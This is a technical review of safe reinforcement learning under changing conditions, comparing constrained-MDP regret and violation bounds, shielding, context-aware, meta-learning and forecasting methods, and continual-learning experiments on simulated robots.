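*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) improves on the 2024 result by leaving changes in reward out of C. If the agent observes the reward and constraint cost of every action after each round, including the ones it did not take, its regret and positive violation are both of order √K + C, however much the rewards change.

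A robot normally sees only the results of its own actions. In that case, positive violation is still of order √K + C, but regret rises to √K + C√K. With 10,000 rounds and C = 50, again ignoring constants, the violation bound is 150 and the regret bound is 5,100, about half the total available reward. Once C reaches about √K, the regret bound is uninformative. The agent must also spend roughly the first √K rounds trying all actions equally, including dangerous ones. The method requires a strategy that meets the constraint with a margin in every round.

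*Bandits in Flux* (2026) bounds total constraint violation and dynamic regret, which compares an agent with the best action for each round. An agent can't be expected to match that benchmark if the problem can change without limit, so both bounds depend on how much the problem varies. The algorithm doesn't need to know that amount in advance.

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) studies a forecaster whose predictions serve many agents with different constraints. An agent with low regret over every stretch of time also does well against a benchmark that switches a few times, because its total regret is the sum of its regret between switches. Regret and constraint violation are of order √K if the benchmark meets the constraint with a small margin, which may shrink roughly like 1/√K. With no margin, they are of order K^(2/3).

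### Doing without strict feasibility

Slow change can eliminate a safety margin, and a proof that relies on that margin then no longer applies. Without a margin, a growing Lagrange multiplier is not guaranteed to fall again.

Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, solve this by subtracting a correction from the multiplier's running total in every round. The correction's size adapts to how large the multiplier has been. For problems without states, they prove regret of order √K and positive violation of almost the same order, without assuming any margin. The agent learns the whole reward and cost function after each round, and the benchmark is a fixed action that is safe in every round.

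Their method also suits an agent that never stops, because it doesn't need K as an input. Many of the other algorithms do, including the one by Wei and colleagues, which uses K to set the length of each block. A common remedy is to plan for 1,000 rounds, then start again with a plan for 2,000, and so on, but this adds restarts.

But this benchmark can become weaker the longer the agent runs, because an action qualifies only if it has been safe in every round so far. The set of qualifying actions can therefore only shrink. After enough changes, the only action left may be to stay parked, and low regret then means only that the agent earns about as much reward as a parked robot. If no action is left, the theorem no longer applies.

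*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) proves a violation bound of order √K for CMDPs with fixed transition probabilities. The bound doesn't require a margin, even when the constraints change arbitrarily. The paper controls positive violation only when the costs come from a fixed distribution, so when the constraints change, safe episodes can again offset unsafe ones. The reward guarantee still depends on a margin, because it promises a fraction of the best reward that any policy could earn, safe or not, and this fraction is zero if the margin is zero.

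The constants in this theorem are far smaller than those of Wei and colleagues, but still large. In the same small problem, with 10 states at each of 10 steps and 5 actions, no policy could cause a violation of more than 10 per episode. The bound on violation stays above that level for more than 20 billion episodes, or about 700 years at one episode per second.

### The results compared

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and everything else that doesn't depend on K, C or B.

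| Work | Setting | What may change | Benchmark | Regret | Violation | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | Full MDP | Rewards, costs, dynamics | Best safe policy for each episode | K^(2/3)B^(1/3) | K^(2/3)B^(1/3) | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Full MDP | Rewards, costs, dynamics | Best safe policy for each episode | K^(4/5)B^(1/3) | Zero for very large K | Yes |
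| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | Full MDP | Rewards, costs, dynamics | Best safe policy for each episode | K^(8/9)B^(1/3) | Zero for even larger K | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Full MDP | Rewards, costs | Fixed policy, safe on average | √K + C | √K + C | No |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | Full MDP | Rewards, costs | Fixed policy, safe in every episode | √K | √K | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, July 2026 | Full MDP | Rewards, costs | A fraction of the best reward | √K | √K | Yes |
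| Stradi and colleagues, February 2026 | Bandit | Rewards, costs | Fixed strategy, safe on average | √K + C√K | √K + C | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No states | Rewards, costs | Fixed action, safe in every round | √K | √K | No |

None of these results combines changing dynamics with a measure that counts every violation. A wet floor changes the robot's dynamics, so the theorems that cover it use measures in which a month of safe operation can offset a collision.

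### What the theorems leave open about a single episode

All these bounds apply to totals, so they don't guarantee that any particular episode will be safe. Ding and Lavaei acknowledge that, because costs are unknown and keep changing, the agent may miss its threshold in some episodes and can only try to meet it in the long run. They defend this with the example of energy supply, where supply and demand only need to balance over time, but that defence doesn't extend to collisions.

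No algorithm can close this gap without stronger assumptions. If the cost of going can jump by any amount between episodes, past data cannot rule out a violation in the next one. Guaranteeing safety in the next episode requires either an action that stays safe whatever happens or a limit on the size of each change, which a variation budget doesn't provide.

Even positive violation measures a policy's average cost rather than the costs that actually occur. Stradi and colleagues explain in their February 2026 paper that counting actual costs would make the total violation grow in proportion to K, even for the best permitted policy. For example, the warehouse robot exceeds its limit on every shift when it takes the fast route, even if its policy averages exactly 2 near misses.

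## How methods keep an agent safe while it adapts

A limit on total violation doesn't tell an agent what to do in the first shift after a change. In the January survey, Tomashevskiy sorts methods for this period into four classes, according to how they respond to change. Suppose a leaking roof wets one aisle of the warehouse:

| Class | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Passive | Keeps out of the wet aisle and works where the floor is still dry |
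| Reactive | Drives on the wet floor, measures the results and then revises its policy |
| Quick | Recognises a wet floor from its first few stops and adjusts its driving at once |
| Proactive | Expects a leak when rain is forecast and slows down before the floor gets wet |

The restart algorithms of Ding and Lavaei and of Wei and colleagues are reactive because they discard old data and relearn from new data. The classes describe how a method adapts, not how safe it is. Some of the survey's examples come from papers that assume a fixed environment.

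### Passive methods: staying where the old model holds

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that keeps an agent inside a region from which it can always recover, which control theorists call a region of attraction. Every run that starts there stays inside and eventually reaches a target state, such as standing upright.

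They find the region with a Lyapunov function, a score that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers the score at every step from every state with a score of at most c, those states form a region of attraction. An agent that starts in this region stays there and converges to the target.

For example, a self-balancing robot's lean might grow from x degrees to ax between corrections, each of which can remove at most 1 degree. The score is the square of the lean, so it can fall only if ax − 1 is less than x, which requires x to be below 1/(a − 1). If a is 1.2, the robot can recover from any lean below 5 degrees. But in practice a is uncertain. If the robot's model puts a between 1.1 and 1.3, recovery is guaranteed only for leans below 3.3 degrees, because a could be as high as 1.3. Once more data narrow the range to between 1.15 and 1.25, the guarantee extends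 to leans below 4 degrees.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It improves the policy, with a penalty for states where the score might not fall.
2. It finds the largest c for which the score is sure to fall, even in the worst case the model allows. It checks a grid of states and adds a margin for the states in between.
3. Among the actions that are sure to keep the agent in this region, it tries the one whose result is most uncertain.
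4. It adds the result to its model, a Gaussian process.

Engineers must supply a starting policy that works in some small region, a Lyapunov function, a model with reliable error bars, and a limit on how sharply the dynamics vary between neighbouring states. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum. The starting model had too little mass and no friction, yet the algorithm enlarged the safe region and the pendulum never fell. The test used narrower error bars than the theorem requires, so its success doesn't confirm the theorem. The grid also becomes impractically large when the state has many dimensions.

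Like SafeOpt's certificates, this one can become invalid when the dynamics change. If a heavy parcel on top of the robot raises a to 1.5, the robot can recover only from leans below 2 degrees, but its certificate still covers leans of up to 4 degrees. A lean of 3 degrees grows to 3.5, then to 4.25, and the robot falls over. New measurements might not correct the certificate, because the theoretical version of the algorithm keeps only the overlap between new and old error bars. If the old range for a is 1.15 to 1.25 and the new one is 1.45 to 1.55, there is no overlap.

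Tomashevskiy considers recognising a shift the most important part of a passive method, but this algorithm has no step that does this. Engineers could instead take the robust approach and certify only the 2 degrees that are safe with the heaviest load, even when the robot carries nothing.

### Reactive methods: testing a policy before adopting it

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, let an agent adopt a new policy only if it is likely to do at least as well as one that people already trust, such as a doctor's prescription. Their method, SPIN, has five steps:

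1. It divides past episodes into one set for choosing a candidate policy and another for testing it. If it used the same data for both, it would favour candidates that looked good by chance.
2. It estimates what each candidate would have earned in each past episode.
3. It fits a trend to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
4. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast. To do this, it randomly flips the signs of the errors around the trend, fits the trend again, and repeats this many times.
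5. It picks the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound. It adopts this candidate only if, on the test data, its lower bound is above the upper bound for the trusted policy.

The second step is necessary because a different policy collected the data. Suppose the warehouse robot has taken the fast route on 20 per cent of shifts, delivering 10 parcels each time, and the slow route on the rest, delivering 6. A candidate policy would take the fast route 60 per cent of the time. SPIN therefore counts each fast shift three times (0.6/0.2) and each slow shift as half a shift (0.4/0.8). The average is 0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 8.4 parcels per shift, which is what the candidate would have delivered.

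This estimate becomes unreliable when an episode has many decisions, because the weights multiply. If the candidate is three times as likely as the old policy to make each of 20 decisions, the episode gets a weight of about 3.5 billion. The old policy must also have given every action, including dangerous ones, some chance in every state.

"Safe" here means only that the new policy earns no less reward than the trusted one, so SPIN could replace the slow route with the fast one unless near misses reduce the reward. Designers could forecast near misses in the same way and require the forecast's upper bound to stay below the limit, but SPIN does not do this. The test also compares the new policy only with the trusted one, so if a change makes the trusted policy dangerous, a new policy can pass and still be dangerous.

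#### How well the test worked

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They allowed a 5 per cent chance of adopting a policy worse than the trusted one. The table shows how often SPIN adopted a worse policy, compared with a similar method that assumes nothing changes and one that forecasts but has no safety test.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Assumes no change | No safety test |
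|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The method that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made its estimates vary more, so they less often reached the confidence needed to replace the trusted policy. With slow change, the estimates could be wrong and still reach that confidence. This is evidence against the common view that designers can safely ignore gradual change.

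SPIN slightly exceeded its 5 per cent target at the two higher speeds. Its theorem guarantees the right error rate only as the number of past episodes approaches infinity. The target also applies to each update separately, so the risk adds up if the agent keeps updating.

SPIN assumes that the agent's actions do not cause the change and that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, such as a seasonal cycle. It gives no guarantee after a sudden jump, for example when a robot is damaged.

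A limit on how fast the dynamics change would not be enough, as Chandak and colleagues show. If transition probabilities change by ε per episode, a policy's return can change by up to

γε/(1 − γ)² × R,

where R is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 9.9R, or about a tenth of the highest possible return, after a single episode. The bound is tight, so some environments really do change this much.

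### Shields that allow for every possibility

SPIN selects a policy, whereas a shield checks each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that see only part of their environment. The survey's main text classifies this method as reactive because the shield updates its estimate of the environment only after each observation.

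The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given what it has done and observed so far. It permits an action only if, whichever of those states is the true one, the agent will still be able to avoid every unsafe state and reach its goal.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the forklifts are in the left or the right aisle. Both possibilities are on the list, so the shield blocks both aisles. If the robot can stop and scan, it finds out which task it is in without driving into the forklifts. The scan removes the other possibility from the list, and the shield opens the clear aisle. In one test, the shield left a simulated robot with no safe way forward, and the robot scanned the grid.

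To build the shield, engineers need to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield is therefore unusually robust to changes in those probabilities. If the engineers allowed for a one in a thousand chance that the robot slides an extra metre, the shield remains valid when a wet floor raises that chance to one in two. But it fails if they left out a three-metre slide and spilled oil causes one. They can add transitions that may never happen, but each one can make the shield block more actions, and eventually it may block all of them.

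Tomashevskiy describes the guarantee as probabilistic. Carr and colleagues prove the stronger result that the chance of reaching an unsafe state is zero if the model includes every possible transition.

They trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of six tasks in simulated grids. An episode could have at most one violation. The averages for one learning algorithm were:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
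|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Tomashevskiy says the method can guarantee safety in tests even with the shield off. These results contradict that, although phasing the shield out came close. An agent that learned to behave safely behind a shield would also have no protection against a later change in the environment once the shield was removed.

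The shield also helped the agents learn. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal in about 47 steps with one. But a shield doesn't steer an agent towards its goal. In a task where the agent had to evade a faster robot, an agent moving at random reached the exit only 8 per cent of the time with a shield and 1 per cent without.

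The rules of these simulated worlds never changed, so the tests do not show how well a shield works under new conditions. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes a method by Pranger et al. that keeps a shield current by updating transition probabilities from observed behaviour and computing a new shield at regular intervals. If conditions change between updates, the agent relies on a shield built for the old conditions until the next update.

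### Quick methods: working out what has changed

A shield that must be safe on every kind of floor has to treat a dry floor as if it might be wet. Methods that adapt quickly are designed to avoid this extra caution by inferring the current conditions from recent experience.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, call their method CASRL. It first learns a model of normal conditions in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. This is the prior model. In the real task, CASRL works as follows:

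1. A neural network summarises everything that has happened in the current episode. It uses this context to predict how the results of an action will differ from the prior model's predictions.
2. CASRL generates many possible plans, each 20 steps long, and simulates each one repeatedly.
3. It subtracts a penalty for every step at which a plan might lead to an unsafe state. The penalty is so large that no reward can make up for it.
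4. It chooses the plan with the best average result over its worst simulations, takes the first action in that plan, records what happens and plans again.

Judging a plan by its worst simulations makes CASRL cautious. Suppose one plan earns 10 in nine out of ten simulations and loses 50 in the other, while a second plan always earns 3. The first plan has the higher average, at 4. But if CASRL considers only the worst fifth of each plan's simulations, the first plan averages −20, so CASRL picks the second.

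CASRL checks each plan twice, once with the context and once with the prior model alone. The second check helps most early in training, when the network is still inaccurate. It doesn't protect the agent if conditions are worse than the prior model allows for. If the robot needs 1 metre to stop on the simulator's dry floor and 2 metres on the real one, a plan that leaves 1.5 metres for stopping passes the second check. Until the network has data from a few stops, the first check may miss the danger too.

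Designers have to specify which states and actions are safe, and conditions must stay the same within an episode. If the floor gets wet 100 steps into an episode, the context still contains 100 steps on a dry floor, and it may take many steps on the wet floor to outweigh them.

Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on a cart that had to swing a pole upright and on a robot arm that gave medicine to a simulated patient without touching them. The sizes and weights of the pole and cart changed between episodes, as did the way the patient's head moved. CASRL had fewer violations and higher reward than a method that retrained its model at every step. On the cart, most of its violations came in the conditions that differed most from the simulator's. With the patient, most came when the head moved quickly towards the arm.

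#### Adaptive shields

*Adaptive shielding* applies the same idea to shields. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that represents the dynamics as a combination of functions that a neural network learned in advance. As new data arrive, the method finds the combination that fits them best and passes it to both the policy and the shield, so neither needs retraining. The shield predicts the outcomes of several actions that the policy might choose.

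This shield depends on a prediction, whereas the one by Carr and colleagues accounts for every transition on its list. The predictive shield can therefore permit more actions when conditions are good, but it can also let a dangerous action through when the prediction is wrong. Predictions are most likely to be wrong when no combination of the learned functions describes the new conditions well, for example if training covered water on the floor but not oil.

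#### Learning a good starting point

Another way to adapt quickly is to start each task with a policy that needs little adjustment, which meta-learning finds from experience of many tasks. In Meta-SRL, the method in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an inner layer learns the current task, and an outer layer uses the results to choose a better starting policy and learning rate for later tasks. The more similar the tasks are, the lower the guaranteed upper bounds on regret and constraint violation, averaged over all tasks.

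A good starting point for learning may not be safe. Suppose the robot must start to brake 1 metre before an obstacle on a dry floor, 1.4 metres on a dusty one and 2 metres on a wet one. If it begins each task with 1.5 metres, it is always within half a metre of the required distance, so it can adapt quickly. But on a wet floor it hits the obstacle before it adapts. If it begins with 2 metres, it is safe on all three floors and merely stops earlier than necessary on the dry and dusty ones. Meta-SRL's limit on average violation doesn't rule out the first choice.

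Tomashevskiy describes another method, PEARL+, which trains its policy to be safe before it knows the task and to perform well once it does. This would favour starting with 2 metres. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* offers a stronger guarantee that the agent meets its constraints at every step of adaptation. Xu and Zhu's slides on this method, *Safe meta-RL* (2025), give the condition that the starting policy must already satisfy the new task's constraints. If a new floor requires 2.5 metres, neither starting point meets this condition.

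*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) studies agents that can train freely on many tasks but must be safe on the real one. It reports that, in earlier work without safety constraints, the amount of real experience an agent needs can depend on the variety of tasks rather than the number of states and actions. For example, a robot that has practised on three kinds of floor only has to find out which one it is on, but it loses this advantage if the real floor is a fourth kind.

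### Proactive methods: preparing for the next task

Even methods that adapt quickly need evidence of a change before they can respond. Proactive methods predict the next task from the sequence of earlier ones. *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) assumes that the next task depends on the current one, just as an evening lull usually follows an afternoon rush.

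One method treats the choice of a starting policy as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current task, the action is the set of starting parameters for the next task, and the reward depends on how well those parameters work. For example, if a robot has one task in the afternoon and another in the evening, it learns over many days which parameters to start the evening with.

Safety comes from a separate part of the method, policy masking. Tomashevskiy explains how it works:

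1. Someone supplies the unsafe states for each task, such as the edge of a loading dock.
2. The method finds the states and actions that could lead to an unsafe state within a set number of steps.
3. A masking function redirects the policy away from those actions, reducing their probability to almost zero.
4. The agent learns as if there were no constraint, because any policy it tries has to pass through the mask.

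The mask must look far enough ahead to leave the robot time to stop. If the robot needs three steps to stop and the mask looks only one step ahead, the mask will intervene too late for the robot to avoid the edge.

The method predicts good starting parameters but not which states will be unsafe. If the warehouse opens a new loading dock overnight, the robot may start the morning with excellent parameters but no mask for the dock's edge. Tomashevskiy suggests methods should learn to predict the unsafe states of future tasks from context or from similar tasks.

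"All-time safety" also has a limited meaning, because the mask leaves each unsafe action with a very small probability. Over an endless run, these risks add up unless they keep shrinking.

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on standard simulated tasks, including crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice and controlling one-legged and two-legged running robots. They compared it with Meta-SRL and versions of two other methods.

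### LILAC+: forecasting the limits themselves

Xie, Harrison and Finn showed that an agent can improve its reward by predicting hidden parameters before the next episode. In the May paper, Tomashevskiy also uses forecasts to set the safety limits. LILAC+ predicts the context and passes the forecast to three mechanisms, each of which sets its own limit on the agent's actions.

Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The context consisted of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. The predictor counted how often each context had followed another, with a bias towards the current one continuing. It could therefore forecast familiar patterns, but not a new kind of traffic.

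#### Context-based limits

The first mechanism converts the forecast into driving rules that set the limits allowed for four quantities: the smallest gap to the car in front, the smallest gap to merge into, the shortest time to a collision and the highest closing speed. For example, if heavy traffic is likely in a few seconds, the car increases its following distance now. A wrong forecast of light traffic would relax the rules just before heavy traffic arrives.

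#### Adaptation-speed limits

The second mechanism tightens the limits when the ratio of required to achievable adaptation speed is above 1.

In the test, the agent's capacity was the largest recent change in context after which the car returned to permitted actions without an emergency fallback. Like the measure in the July paper, this ignores changes from which the agent failed to recover. The paper's definition also compares a speed, the forecast change divided by the number of steps H, with the capacity, which is the size of a change. If H = 10 and the car expects a change as large as its capacity, the ratio of speed to capacity is 0.1 instead of 1. Unless the code rescales one of them, the mechanism would tighten the limits much less often than intended.

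#### Turning a budget into a limit for each step

The third mechanism converts a limit on total cost into a limit on the next action. If the remaining budget is B and N steps remain, the basic limit is B/N. LILAC+ lowers it when the forecast is risky:

τ = B/N × 1/(1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)).

Here R is the predicted risk, ρ is the adaptation-speed ratio, and α and β set how strongly the limit responds to each. (The paper adds a tiny number to N to avoid dividing by zero.)

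Suppose the car has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, so the basic limit is 0.1. If αR = 0.5, β = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the limit falls to 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the car then uses 0.05 at each of the first 50 steps, it has 7.5 left for the remaining 50. Because it used less early in the run, the basic limit rises to 0.15, and the adjusted one to 0.075 if the forecast stays the same.

If no step costs more than its share B/N, the total cannot exceed the budget in any run. This is stricter than the usual CMDP constraint, which limits only the average over many runs. However, the agent must judge an action by its predicted cost. If that prediction is an average, a manoeuvre with a 5 per cent chance of a near miss has a predicted cost of 0.05 and may be permitted, even though a near miss would use up 1 unit of the budget.

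The formula also requires a value for N, but an agent that never stops has no such value. Designers could set a new budget for every shift, but this would limit the harm per shift, not over the agent's lifetime. A single budget for an endless run would make B/N zero from the start.

#### How LILAC+ chooses an action

LILAC+ permits an action only if it satisfies all three limits. If the policy proposes an action that doesn't, a shield replaces it with a permitted action or a fallback. Training can also use these limits to penalize unsafe actions, so the policy learns to propose fewer of them.

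Tomashevskiy proves that the chosen action satisfies all the current limits if some permitted action exists. This follows almost directly from how the shield works. The proof does not establish that the limits are right. That depends on accurate detection and forecasts, a correct conversion into driving rules, and changes that are not too large.

#### What the experiment found

Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained agent and with one whose limits stayed the same in all conditions. The table shows averages over 30 runs with strong changes in context. Clearance is how much room the car kept around itself.

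| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Most of the reduction in violations came from having limits at all, since fixed limits achieved about 98 per cent of it. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remaining violations, but its reward was 8 per cent lower than with fixed limits. Fixed limits reduced reward by about 0.36 units for each violation they prevented, while LILAC+ reduced it by about 3 units for each further violation it prevented. This larger reduction may well be worthwhile if the violations are collisions.

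The paper doesn't compare LILAC+ with stricter fixed limits, which might also have reduced violations while giving up some reward. LILAC+ had fewer violations than the car with fixed limits while keeping less clearance, which is some evidence that it did more than drive cautiously all the time. A better test would tighten the fixed limits until the reward fell to 109.70 and then compare the violations. The paper also tests versions of LILAC+ without one or two of its three mechanisms. The full version had the fewest violations, which shows that the mechanisms work better together, but not whether stricter fixed limits would do as well.

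The reported spread is also puzzling. The paper defines a violation count as the number of steps with a violation, and whole numbers that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Yet the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.01 for LILAC+'s violations across runs. Each figure may be an average over many episodes, but the paper does not say so.

The biggest limitation is that the detector reads the context from the simulator, so the test leaves out most of the delay and error involved in detecting a change. A real car would have to use its sensors to infer how dense the traffic is, how aggressive other drivers are, and how unreliable the sensors themselves are.

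## What experiments have found: safety, reward and forgetting together

Tomashevskiy's test of LILAC+ measured violations and reward, but not how well the car drove when an earlier kind of traffic returned. Coursey and colleagues measured safety, reward and forgetting together in April 2026. They trained eight algorithms on simulated robots, five times each with different random seeds.

### Two damaged runners and a coffee mug

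The first robot is a two-legged "half-cheetah" that earns reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. Its speed limit is 3.2096 m/s, and each step above the limit has a cost of 1. The cheetah's body changes every million steps, in this order: intact, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, back leg missing, intact, front leg missing, intact. A four-legged "ant" with a limit of 2.6222 m/s goes through the same sequence, but loses both front legs or both back legs at once.

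The other robot is an arm that has to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. An episode continues after a spill, so a fallen mug keeps adding cost until the episode ends or the arm sets it upright. The original benchmark has ten tasks, but Coursey and colleagues found that on-policy methods could not reliably learn most of them in the time available.

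The agents always knew when their task had changed. All eight algorithms are on-policy:

| Algorithm | Treatment of safety | Treatment of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | None | None |
| CPO (constrained policy optimization) | Limits expected cost at each update | None |
| PPO-Lag | Lagrange multiplier | None |
| CPPO-PID | Multiplier that responds to excess cost, its build-up and how fast cost is rising | None |
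| PPO+EWC | None | Penalises changes to important weights |
| Experience replay | None | Draws half its training data from up to 5 million stored experiences |
| Safe EWC | Fixed penalty in the reward | Same as PPO+EWC |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | Gives less protection to weights behind costly actions | Modified version of PPO+EWC |

### Elastic weight consolidation and its safe variants

When a network has only one weight, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can only compromise between an old task and a new one, as the example with the braking distance showed. A real network has many weights, and EWC protects some more than others. It minimises

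loss on the new task + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.) Fᵢ is the weight's importance, called its Fisher information. To estimate it, the algorithm records the agent's steps at the end of the old task. At each step, it calculates how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of the action the agent took. Fᵢ is the average square of that number.

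Suppose λ = 2, and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.025. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing the second weight. The algorithm adds another penalty after every task, so seven penalties apply during the cheetah's eighth and last task.

Safe EWC trains on the reward r − 5c instead of r, where c is the cost. If we ignore effort, the cheetah's reward per step equals its speed, so running at the limit earns about 3.2. Above the limit it loses 5 per step, so it earns more by speeding only if it runs faster than about 8.2 m/s.

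Cost-Fisher EWC changes the importances but not the reward, so nothing in the algorithm discourages the cheetah from speeding. It multiplies each recorded step's contribution to Fᵢ by 1/(c + 1), on the theory that weights behind unsafe actions should be protected less. For the cheetah, c is 0 or 1, so an unsafe step counts half as much as a safe one. If every recorded step were unsafe, all the importances would halve, which is the same as running PPO+EWC with half the λ.

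### How the three quantities are measured

Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of a task. Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit to a task minus the reward at the start of the next. Coursey and colleagues normalise forgetting by dividing it by the rise in reward during learning. For example, if a cheetah earns 200 at first, 2,200 after training and 1,200 when the task returns, its normalised forgetting is (2,200 − 1,200)/(2,200 − 200) = 0.5. A negative value means that the agent earned more when the task returned than at the end of the previous visit. For the arm, success rate replaces reward.

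Total cost is the sum of the costs recorded during training, divided by the number of visits to the task. It probably adds up averages that the software recorded at intervals, rather than counting every unsafe step. PPO's final reward on the intact cheetah was 3,892 over an episode of 1,000 steps, so it ran at an average of at least 3.9 m/s, well above the limit. Yet its total cost for a visit of a million steps was about 20,000, which, if the total counted unsafe steps, would mean that it broke the limit in only 2 per cent of them. Total cost can still be used to rank the algorithms, but not to work out how often each one broke the limit.

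### Results on the cheetah and the ant

| Algorithm | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
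| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC had the lowest total cost on both robots. On the cheetah, it also forgot less than every algorithm except experience replay, but its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's. Cost-Fisher EWC had about the same total cost as PPO+EWC. Experience replay ran out of memory on the ant.

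Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent safe is fundamentally in tension with preventing it from forgetting. Their results give this only limited support. On the cheetah, CPPO-PID, a safe method with no protection against forgetting, forgot exactly as much as PPO+EWC. Plain PPO did too, so EWC by itself made no difference to this measure. On the ant, PPO-Lag, another safe method, had the lowest forgetting score.

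CPO is the only safe method that forgot much more than the others on both robots, and it differs from them in more than its constraint. It builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO) instead of PPO. On the cheetah, its network was also four times as wide as the other safe methods', and its learning rate was about three times as high. Any of these differences could have caused the extra forgetting. Running TRPO with the same settings but no constraint would help separate the causes.

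PPO-Lag's near-perfect score on the ant is also misleading, because gains on two tasks cancelled a loss on the third. When each task returned, PPO-Lag earned 222 more reward than at the end of its previous turn with the intact ant, 310 more with the back legs missing, and 537 less with the front legs missing, for an average loss of about 2. Most algorithms were still learning to control the ant until late in the sequence, so practice on one task often helped with another and hid what the agent had forgotten.

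### What low cost means when the limit is on speed

Total cost favours Safe EWC because it counts all cost, not just the excess over the limit of 25 set for CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID. Once those three methods meet the limit, their training does not push cost any lower. Safe EWC has no limit and loses reward for every unsafe step, so its lower total cost does not mean that it met the constraint better than CPO did.

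On the intact cheetah, Safe EWC's total cost was clearly lower than CPO's, averaging 433 (standard deviation 138) against 832 (standard deviation 89). With the front leg missing, CPO's cost averaged 39 and Safe EWC's averaged 359, but Safe EWC's standard deviation was 613, and five runs with that much variation are too few to rank the two algorithms. The evidence for Safe EWC's advantage on the ant is much stronger, because its cost was far lower than CPO's on all three tasks and the runs varied much less.

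A speed limit is also an unusually easy constraint, because a robot that runs badly is automatically safe. Experience replay had a low cost on the cheetah mainly because it barely learned to run. Losing a leg also made the cheetah slower and therefore safer by this measure. PPO, which ignores safety, had a total cost of about 20,000 on the intact cheetah but only 903 with the front leg missing and 1,196 with the back leg missing. By contrast, a wet floor makes a warehouse robot more dangerous if it keeps driving as before. The cheetah and the ant can also meet the limit at any time by standing still, so these tests never put an agent in a situation where every action is unsafe.

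### Results on the arm

The arm cannot earn a good score just by moving slowly, because it has to reach past the mug.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 | 245,724 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 | 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 | 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 | 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 | 207,225 |
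| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 | 23,110 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 | 251,985 |

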